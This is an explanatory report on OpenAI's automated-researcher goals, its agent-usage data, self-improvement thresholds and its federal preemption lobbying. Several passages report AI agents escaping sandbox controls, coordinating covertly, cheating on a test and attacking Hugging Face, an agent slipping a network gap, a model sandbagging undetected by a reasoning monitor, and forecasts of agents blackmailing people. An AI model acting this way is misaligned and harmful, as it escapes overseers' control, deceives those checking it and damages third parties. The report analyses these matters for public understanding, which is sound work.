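# OpenAI's leaders on automated AI researchers and light-touch federal oversight

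## What OpenAI means by an automated AI researcher

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, plans to automate a large part of AI research, including the work that goes into its own models. In 2025, it announced that it aims to have what it calls an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That year it also asked the US government for light oversight, in the form of voluntary testing for developers and protection from state AI laws.

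Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, leads its research and has written the most about where it is heading. Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, runs policy and presents the company's case to governments.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then helps build the next. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and value. It is a research problem because developers train models instead of writing out their behavior line by line, and cannot be sure how a model will act in situations unlike its training. Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the US Commerce Department body that tests the most capable models.

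### The goals of October 2025

OpenAI announced its research goals on 28 October 2025, the same day it announced a new corporate structure. In the livestream *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), Pachocki said the company was planning for AI research interns by September 2026. These systems would use a great deal of computing power to speed up the work of its human researchers. He said the next goal was "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher by March of 2028", which could deliver larger research projects autonomously. Altman repeated both dates in a post on X on 29 October and said the intern would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips used to train and run AI models.

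Pachocki warned that he might be wrong about the dates. Altman told viewers that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before", and wrote in his post that the company might "totally fail". He said he published the goals anyway because the possible effects were large enough for the public to have an interest in knowing. He also thought a dated target was more useful than another attempt to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he called hugely overloaded. OpenAI would aim for an automated researcher by a certain month "and define what that means". Most of the definition came in interviews and company posts over the next eleven months.

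Pachocki measured progress by how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model can do, and he put the models of the time at about five hours. His evidence was that they matched the best contestants at events such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest whose rounds last five hours. That is a generous basis for a claim about research, since contest problems come with an exact statement and a scoring system. Pachocki made a related point in an April 2026 podcast, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He said that even when the goal of a year-long problem is perfectly clear, what to do on the first day is an open-ended question. A system that takes on longer tasks must therefore make more of the choices itself, as well as keep working for longer.

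He expected the horizon to keep growing quickly, partly because models could use far more computing power on a single problem, up to entire data centers for the most important ones. He said superintelligence, which he defined as systems smarter than people on a large number of critical abilities, could be less than a decade away.

### From coding assistant to full recursive self-improvement

A hypothetical project helps distinguish the systems OpenAI talks about. Suppose the company wants its models to admit when they do not know an answer instead of guessing.

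With a coding assistant, a human researcher does most of the thinking. She decides that guessing is worth working on and comes up with an idea, such as rewarding the model during training when it admits it doesn't know. The assistant writes the training script, then she starts the runs, reads the results and decides whether the idea worked. OpenAI was already working this way by the spring of 2026, when Pachocki said on the podcast that the company used Codex, its coding tool, for most of its coding.

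OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the 6 September post announcing that the company had met its first goal, defines the intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks" while people direct it. Some of those tasks would take an experienced researcher several days. In the example, the researcher still picks the question and supplies the idea. The intern then runs the whole test. It writes the code, launches the experiments, fixes what breaks and reports a result for her to judge.

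Pachocki said on the podcast that an automated AI researcher would work mostly on its own for longer than an intern and need less specific tasks. An intern can act on a particular technical idea for improving a model. He did not expect any system in 2026 to act on an order like "go solve alignment". Given only the aim of fewer wrong guesses, an automated researcher would choose which ideas to try, run the experiments over a long period and drop failures along the way. It would therefore have to judge many intermediate results itself, and Pachocki named teaching models to evaluate partial progress as one of the open research problems. According to The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, he also said that a person who wants to build something larger with an intern must still supervise it and supply the overall vision.

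It is less clear who chooses the research questions at this level. Kahn's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own. Pachocki wants people "in charge and setting the goals", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, a report on an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review in March 2026. In the same interview he imagined "a whole research lab in a data center". Kahn's and Pachocki's descriptions are compatible if people set the goal and the system picks the narrower questions beneath it. For example, a person might ask for fewer wrong guesses, and the system might decide to look for the cause in the training data. But how much the system chooses depends on how broad the goal is. If the goal were "make the next model better", the system would choose nearly everything.

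In full RSI, AI systems would themselves decide whether guessing deserves attention, run the experiments, judge them and build the result into a successor, which would start the next round. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes this as AI systems independently driving "successive generations of increasingly capable AI". He says that this is not happening today and that OpenAI should not pursue it until it can be done safely.

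OpenAI has not used the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) consistently. Its policy proposal *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement" and defined RSI as AI development accelerated by AI. Three months later, Lehane wrote that agents doing several days' worth of research did not amount to RSI. Both statements can be true, because Lehane meant autonomous RSI. Under the June definition, though, even a coding assistant counts if its developer uses it to build the next model. That had already happened by February. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped develop the model.

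The gap between these levels matters because many experts think full automation of AI research would speed up progress massively, in what they call an "intelligence explosion", according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch also notes that nobody has had a good direct measure of how close full automation is. It has since divided AI research into phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. OpenAI adopted the scheme for its own measurements. An AI intern works mostly on building and running. The 2028 system would also have to take on design, analysis and at least part of deciding what to work on.

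### How the 2028 goal changed

In October 2025 OpenAI's goal was a "fully automated" researcher by March 2028. On 8 June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by that date AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction of our research" in tandem with OpenAI's own researchers. They added that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and called such a future dangerous and unfulfilling. In September OpenAI described the goal, still set for March 2028, as an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment.

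OpenAI clarified the role of people in its goal more than it narrowed the goal. Nobody in the livestream had said that people would no longer be involved in the work, and in March, well before the June plan, Pachocki was already talking about people setting the goals. The phrase "under human supervision" also rules out very little, since a supervisor might approve every experiment or read one report a month.

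The June wording did, however, lower the standard for success. AI could do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research without completing a single project from start to finish, for example if agents wrote the code and ran the experiments on every project while people still chose the questions and judged the answers. A large group of interns might meet that standard but would not meet the 2025 one, at least on an ordinary reading of "fully automated". OpenAI has not specified the fraction, so it will have considerable room in March 2028 to decide whether it has succeeded.

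### Why OpenAI wants to automate research

One reason is alignment. Altman and Pachocki argued in June that AI doing AI research will set the pace of progress within a few years. Alignment is a hard research problem, they argued, so researchers will need AI systems that test ideas and find mistakes alongside them to keep up. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September, Pachocki (2026) describes the central difficulty as generalization, meaning whether a model keeps the values it learned in training when it encounters something new. There is no satisfactory theory of this, and he thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI.

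In the meantime, OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In the livestream, Pachocki described this as a promising but fragile tool. By September, he said OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing", because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

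That makes help more urgent, but it also weakens the case for getting it from an automated researcher. People would have to trust safety findings from a system whose reasoning is becoming harder to check. The same system would also speed up all AI research, including work that makes models more powerful. Pachocki observes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. Because a model's coding ability is easier to measure than its values, an automated researcher may well be better at raising capability than at alignment unless OpenAI deliberately works against that. The company says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace.

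Another reason is competition. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research toward RSI because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He compares this to the company's decision around 2017 to seek far more computing power than it had planned for, which it also saw as necessary to stay at the frontier and influence AGI's effect on the world. This reason is much weaker for everyone outside OpenAI, since any rival could say the same. Pachocki more or less grants this when he adds that greatly accelerating the research may not be the right choice for researchers as a group.

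He calls defense the strongest argument. AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems. He expects that some agents will pursue objectives of their own, and will bargain with people, trick them or blackmail them to get help. AI may also make it easier to engineer pathogens. Powerful, aligned AI could secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections, but someone has to build it first. This argument supports training smarter models quickly, but it supports automating research only if automation is the way to get those models.

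Kahn objects that the argument is circular because it offers more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. He is partly right. Wanting a defense is not circular if other developers will build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI does, and Lehane expects models from around the world, including ones that anyone can download, to approach today's frontier. But OpenAI is also one of the developers that others need defending from. Kahn reports that weeks before the essay appeared, a swarm of OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. If every leading company speeds up to defend itself against the rest, each adds to the danger it cites. The argument also doesn't establish how fast OpenAI needs to go. It supports having defenses that are good enough for the threat, which does not necessarily require going as fast as possible.

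Pachocki's essay already contained a reply of sorts. He sees two options: steering automated research toward alignment, monitoring and ways to keep people involved, or coordinating to slow development until there is confidence in those measures. He wants "a combination of both". Racing ahead regardless of the consequences seems absurd to him, and he writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

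Kahn finds this somewhat at odds with the defense argument, but the two are compatible if all the leading developers slow down. The threat from their models would then grow more slowly, and OpenAI would need less speed to defend against it. If OpenAI slows down alone, which Pachocki says it will do when necessary, defense and competition both become reasons to speed up again. This is why his reply puts so much emphasis on coordination, including safety standards that would bind every developer.

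A restriction at OpenAI gives some evidence of how much a company's own restraint achieves. In August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable new model, after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI reported that computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work it analyzed fell by 59.2 percent over the following week. Researchers moved to other models, and the increase in computing power used for those models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

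## Whether OpenAI reached its 2026 goal

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had the research intern it had promised for that month. The data it published in the same post is mostly about how much researchers use AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. Much less of the data is about how fast the research is going.

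### How much researchers use agents

The best-known figure is OpenAI's count of 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, as of mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, totaled across OpenAI's research organization. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

The figure counts only hours, though Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound like three extra researchers for every human one. A single agent running day and night logs three eight-hour workdays every day, and an hour it spends on a dead end counts as much as an hour in which it finds a serious bug.

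OpenAI also ranked its researchers by how much they used agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. These amounts are what an outside customer would pay for the same work, so they measure the volume of use, not what OpenAI spent. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Given the gap between the median and the 90th percentile, a minority of heavy users probably accounts for much of the 3.1.

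Some evidence suggests that the agents are useful. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and OpenAI found no sign that they were asking people elsewhere instead. Attendance also fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them.

### How much the research has sped up

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over the same period. Researchers with more chips would probably run more experiments even without agents, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from Codex. It also doesn't show how many of the experiments produced useful information.

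The success rates come closest to testing the definition of an intern. OpenAI had an AI classifier review tasks that researchers gave to agents between January and July, estimate how long each would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. However, OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish and left out those where the classifier was uncertain. This probably overstates how often the agents succeed, since models tend to do best where success is easy to check.

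Over the latest six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. This is compatible with the goal, because an intern is supposed to work under direction. But OpenAI's definition also includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days, and OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. The evidence is therefore weakest for these multi-day tasks, which are the most ambitious part of the definition.

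OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's phases of AI research and found that high-level planning was a minimal share. That share is a poor measure of who does the planning, because a decision to drop a project might take one sentence while the code for a single experiment might take thousands of lines. Planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities and judge the results is better evidence.

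OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep pace with these measures, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck. If coding and running experiments take up half of a researcher's time, and agents make that half five times as fast, the whole job still takes 60 percent as long as before, so the researcher works about 1.7 times as fast.

### The objection that OpenAI graded itself

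Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured it and judged the result itself. The objection is fair. When OpenAI announced the goal in October 2025, it didn't specify what success rate an intern had to reach or how much help the intern could have, so almost any useful research agent could have met the goal.

Still, the goal was modest, and outside evidence makes the claim plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, which fits OpenAI's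 description of an intern quite well.

METR, however, tests models on set tasks that they must finish without help, whereas OpenAI looked at real work on which researchers could step in. A model with a 27-hour horizon also fails half the tasks of that length, because METR defines the horizon at a 50 percent success rate. And the horizon is weak evidence of how well models do work without a checkable answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An intern can leave such judgments to a person, but the automated researcher planned for 2028 would have to make many of them itself.

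METR has come closer to measuring research progress at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. This kind of estimate is more useful than agent-workdays because it concerns the results of the research. Outside readers can't fully check it either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

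OpenAI has since begun to bring in outside evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR and three other organizations that will evaluate OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's summary of their work does not mention measuring how much AI speeds up its research.

OpenAI probably reached its goal as it had defined it, but its data don't provide a good estimate of how much faster its research now moves.

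### The July incident and the pause in training

Agents like these also carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, though no person had directed them to. A main cause was that agents were trying to cheat on the test, which included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved.

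Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that required testing only before public release would not have covered it. OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams noticed some of the behavior in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In RL, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI wanted time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned RL run was still on hold on 18 August. Other research continued or resumed under stricter controls. OpenAI quarantined the model behind the incident.

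A smaller breach in September tested the new monitoring. An agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though a person or an automated system must still decide to give that order.

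### What the August restriction did to computing power

When a company limits work on one model, it can use more computing power on others, as happened after the August restriction moved Astra into more secure research environments. In the RL work OpenAI analyzed, computing power for Astra-class models fell 59.2 percent, while computing power for other models rose 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall.

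OpenAI gave these changes as percentages, but they are enough to work out how much of the total Astra had been using. Call Astra's share before the restriction *A*, so that the other models had 1 − *A*. The fall was 0.592*A* and the rise was 0.172(1 − *A*). Since the rise was 85 percent of the fall:

0.172(1 − *A*) = 0.85 × 0.592*A*

This gives an *A* of about 0.25, so about 25 of every 100 chips were used for Astra-class models and 75 for others. Astra lost about 15 and the other models gained about 13, so the total fell by only about 2.

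The restriction had a large effect if it was meant to reduce the risk from Astra's hacking ability, because work on Astra fell by more than half. But if it was meant to slow AI research, it mostly failed, because 13 of the 15 chips were moved to other models. A law aimed at a single model would have the same problem. To slow research as a whole, a law would have to cover the company's total computing power, or at least every model capable enough to be a good substitute.

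One week at one company is weak evidence, and a chip moved to a weaker model may contribute less to progress. OpenAI was also free to move its chips anywhere. But it reached much the same conclusion, writing that debates about the pace of AI should also consider where restricted computing power goes.

### OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI's own rules for AI that speeds up AI research are in its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for AI self-improvement, cybersecurity, and biological and chemical risks.

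A model reaches High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognize this from either a superhuman AI research scientist or models improving by a full generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

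The framework calls for stronger security controls at High, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at that level. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI has not yet specified the Critical safeguards for self-improvement, and it has committed to halting further development at that level until it does. Critical therefore matters most for an automated researcher used only inside the company.

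OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and rated it Critical in cybersecurity but below High in self-improvement. In one of the five self-improvement tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to diagnose 41 real bugs from the company's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05 percent, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which OpenAI said was below its indicative threshold for High.

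That rating seems less certain than the test scores suggest. High is defined by how much a model helps researchers, which test scores measure only indirectly. Three days after publishing the system card, OpenAI reported that agents were doing multi-day research tasks and that the median researcher used them daily. The rating may still be right, because an intern who needs steering is less capable than a mid-career engineer.

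The tests also depend on the model trying its best. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor reading only its written reasoning caught less than 11 percent of cases on one test and none on another. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to do this. Astra was following instructions, so the result does not show that it underperformed on the self-improvement tests, but it does make a low score on them less reassuring.

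Outside evaluators could at least check how OpenAI draws the line. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, argues that independent bodies should decide when a model crosses a threshold. Its author found that in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, self-improvement was the only category without an outside evaluator. The Astra card has the same gap. An outside firm tested the model's hacking ability, but OpenAI reports only its own tests of self-improvement.

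OpenAI plans to replace parts of this system. In August it said it needed an approach beyond the current framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. This rule would apply to a model in training regardless of its self-improvement score or whether it is ever released to the public. OpenAI was still working on the framework to put this into practice.

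## The 2025 proposal: voluntary testing in return for protection from state laws

OpenAI's own framework leaves decisions about an automated researcher with OpenAI, and the company's 2025 proposals to the US government would have done the same. Under the proposals, AI companies could choose to let federal agencies test their models. In return, a federal law would shield participating companies from state rules on the same risks.

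The idea first appeared in OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, *AI in America*, published on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. A fuller version followed on 13 March in a submission that Lehane (2025) signed and sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was collecting comments for a national AI Action Plan.

### The terms of the exchange

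A company that joined would give the government access to its models and keep it informed about their risks and abilities. Company staff and federal experts would design tests together and could run some of them at secure federal sites.

In return, the government would share classified intelligence about threats, such as foreign attempts to steal a company's technology. It would also help companies reduce the risk that their models assist with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would protect the information companies shared and make it easier for them to win government contracts. Companies would deal with a single "front door" at the Commerce Department instead of many agencies.

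The most valuable part of the offer was the liability protections participants would receive, including preemption of state regulations that focus on "frontier model security". Lehane gave the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed liability on developers of large AI models. OpenAI (2024) had opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Lehane described the company's side of the exchange as "purely voluntary and optional". Neither document gave the government power to delay or block a model that did badly on a test. OpenAI also left open whether a company would keep its legal protection if it joined and later withheld a model.

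Voluntary testing does happen. In September 2026 Altman confirmed that the government had reviewed Astra and said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). But under the 2025 proposal, a statute would have protected the company from state law, while each test would have depended on the company's willingness.

This design can reasonably be defended as a way to get companies to volunteer. In a Bloomberg interview carried by Insurance Journal, Lehane said part of the incentive to take part should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". If only participants get protection, companies that refuse testing must still follow state laws. That is an incentive only if states have rules that companies want to escape. In March 2025 states had very few on frontier model safety, so a company could have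 refused testing and lost little. SB 1047 had failed, and the law that California did enact that September was the first of its kind, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

In the January version, OpenAI was vaguer about who would run the program, mentioning only "national security agencies". Preemption would have covered the types of risk that those agencies handled. In March, Lehane proposed putting the Commerce Department in charge, in coordination with the White House's AI czar, and suggested "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. He also added the protection from liability.

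OpenAI's attitude to the states hardened between the two documents. In January it wrote that states had a "vital role", by which it meant supporting experiments with AI in areas such as education and health care, not regulating frontier models. In March, Lehane listed the states' separate AI laws among China's strategic advantages.

OSTP could not grant OpenAI's main request, the preemption of state laws. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that this would take an act of Congress. Law professor Oliver Roberts explains in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) that the power to preempt comes from the Constitution's supremacy clause, but Congress has to pass a law to use it. Congress would also have to define AI and decide which state laws to override.

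Roberts supports preemption and suggests that Congress could limit it to the training, testing and deployment of frontier models. Congress could replace state rules with federal standards, or forbid state rules without replacing them. OpenAI's plan was closer to the second approach, because the federal program it offered in place of state rules was voluntary.

### The case for preemption

Lehane began with the 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced by March 2025, and argued that a patchwork of state rules would bog down innovation. By August, OpenAI (2025) put the number at 1,000.

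The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden, since many bills never become law. Many of the 781 also had little to do with frontier models. Insurance Journal describes measures on subjects ranging from deepfakes to bias. Lehane promised relief from all 781, but the preemption he spelled out covered only rules on frontier model security, so it would have left a law on deepfakes in place. If all 781 bills were part of the problem, his proposal would have solved only a small part of it.

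Different state laws also would not necessarily require companies to build models differently for each state. Roberts warns that California, home to most of the leading AI companies, could effectively dictate AI policy for the whole country. If he is right, companies would mostly follow one strict set of rules. Similarly, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that most American companies of any size apply European privacy rules across the United States because it is more efficient. Companies would still have to file duplicate reports, and two states could pass conflicting rules. But much of the dispute is about who writes the common rule and how strict it should be.

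Lehane then argued that the burden would help China. States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, so only the American companies would slow down. He cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

He gave no estimate of how much any state law would slow an American company. Altman's answers in May suggest that regulation was not the biggest constraint. When a senator asked what the country needed to stay ahead, Altman began with infrastructure and said that nothing else would help if the country got that wrong. Altman did say that OpenAI often launched products later in the European Union because of the long process a model had to go through first. That is a good argument against a slow approval process, but a weaker one against a state law that makes a company publish its safety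 practices.

Some rules might even help American companies compete. *Star-Spangled AI*, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in response to the January Blueprint, argues that industries such as health care and finance need safeguards before they will trust AI enough to use it widely. Smith told the senators that the race with China would depend most on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. If so, a rule that slows development slightly but makes customers more willing to buy could be worth having. Neither OpenAI nor its critics measured the two effects.

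The argument from expertise is better. Federal agencies have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, and a state would struggle to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. But many safety rules, such as requiring a developer to publish a safety plan or report an accident, don't require that knowledge.

Federal expertise is also a reason to give federal testers more power. Just Security compared the submissions to OSTP and found that Anthropic wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute and give it statutory authority. Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, agreed with OpenAI about preemption, but the Roundtable wanted it as part of federal AI legislation that would also protect consumers.

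Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that in its January offer OpenAI "concedes very little and requests total preemption" of state safety rules. The group did praise the Blueprint's plans for closer cooperation between developers and national security agencies. "Total" is close to accurate for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models, but it is somewhat too strong overall, because states could still have regulated matters outside those agencies' work, such as biased hiring software.

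The complaint that OpenAI conceded little is harder to answer, because the company was already working with the AI Safety Institute voluntarily and was largely offering to continue. A formal program might have drawn in developers that were not cooperating and given the government better testing facilities, but neither benefit required a ban on state rules.

### An automated researcher under the 2025 plan

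Neither the Blueprint nor the submission contains a rule on using AI to develop AI. Lehane did write that the "calendar time it takes to improve an AI model keeps decreasing". His evidence was that computers once took 20 years to beat people at a new benchmark, then five, and by 2025 only one or two. These figures don't measure how much of the research AI was doing. He saw no reason for the trend to stop soon but did not discuss what it would mean for oversight. If models improve faster, government testers have less time to examine each one before the next arrives.

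Altman repeated the claim to the Senate in *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025). He came closer to discussing recursive self-improvement when Senator John Fetterman asked him about the singularity. Altman said some people use that word for what happens as AI tools "start helping us to create next future iterations". He recommended "humility and some caution" but proposed no policy in his answer. Less than six months later, he and Pachocki announced the goal of an automated researcher.

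If OpenAI had built that researcher under the 2025 plan and used it only inside the company, it could have told the Commerce Department about it. Federal experts could then have tested whether the system was good at hacking or designing weapons. But the plan did not require companies to report any model, so OpenAI could also have kept the system secret. If tests had shown that the system was dangerous, the government could have advised OpenAI to stop using it but could not have ordered it to.

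If a state had tried to fill the gap by requiring companies to disclose such systems, preemption would probably have blocked the law as a rule on frontier model security. The submission mentions companies' "internal work" only once, where Lehane asks the government to reduce barriers to such work in areas related to national security.

### Altman's Senate testimony

Altman defended the same general approach before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. The chairman, Ted Cruz, asked him how harmful it would be to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI like the one Cruz attributed to the EU. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of the hearing.

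Lima-Strong's introduction describes Altman as rejecting proposals that developers vet their systems before release, but Cruz had asked him only about government approval, and had worded the question in a way that made approval hard to defend. Altman did not object to testing itself. He told another senator that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process and had found problems the company missed.

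When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and added that "some policy is good", though he had become more afraid of it going too far. He was less clear about which policy he wanted. He called for one "light touch" federal framework and said that complying with 50 sets of state rules would be very difficult. The other three witnesses said yes when asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set AI standards. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

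This was a considerable change from 2023, when Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI, as Peter Wildeford recalls in *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*. A license is a form of prior approval. Altman told Schatz that he had grown more worried about overregulation as he "learned more about how the world works". Wildeford's main guess was that Altman was representing his business and adapting to a new political mood. Both explanations can be true, and the testimony doesn't show how much each contributed.

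### The Action Plan and California's SB 53

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, adopted much of the testing half of OpenAI's proposal. Under the plan, CAISI would evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. The plan also directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective. This put pressure on states but did not give developers immunity from state laws.

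OpenAI then sought something similar from California, where lawmakers were considering the safety bill SB 53. In an 11 August letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked him to treat some developers as already compliant with state requirements. A developer would qualify by signing the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments for companies that build general-purpose AI models, or by making a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The letter did not name SB 53.

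This proposal offered the same exchange as the one in March, but it did not need Congress because California would have set aside its own rules. Lehane argued that those rules would be duplication, since the EU code already imposed requirements similar to many that California was considering. That is a fair point about companies that sign the code and follow it, but he proposed that either the code or voluntary federal testing should be enough. A developer could have skipped the code, agreed to the testing and counted as compliant with state rules on entirely different matters, such as what it had to publish. OpenAI had already committed to both, so the arrangement would have required nothing new from it.

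Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers, which have less money to spend on compliance. That request is easier to defend, and California could have granted it without exempting OpenAI.

On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which placed safety and disclosure requirements on developers of the most advanced models. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

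### Greg Brockman and Leading the Future

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used his own money to help fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides state laws. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in planned funding. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support AI-friendly politicians from both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back.

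Brockman and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million. The Brockmans' gifts were personal, so they are evidence of what OpenAI's president wanted, not of the company's official position, though the two were close in 2025.

The group's largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on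 AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally.

Both networks then became more cautious as public anger over data centers and jobs grew. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published days before the November election, found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Two groups linked to Leading the Future did spend $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

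## Oversight of superintelligence and the 2026 call for mandatory rules

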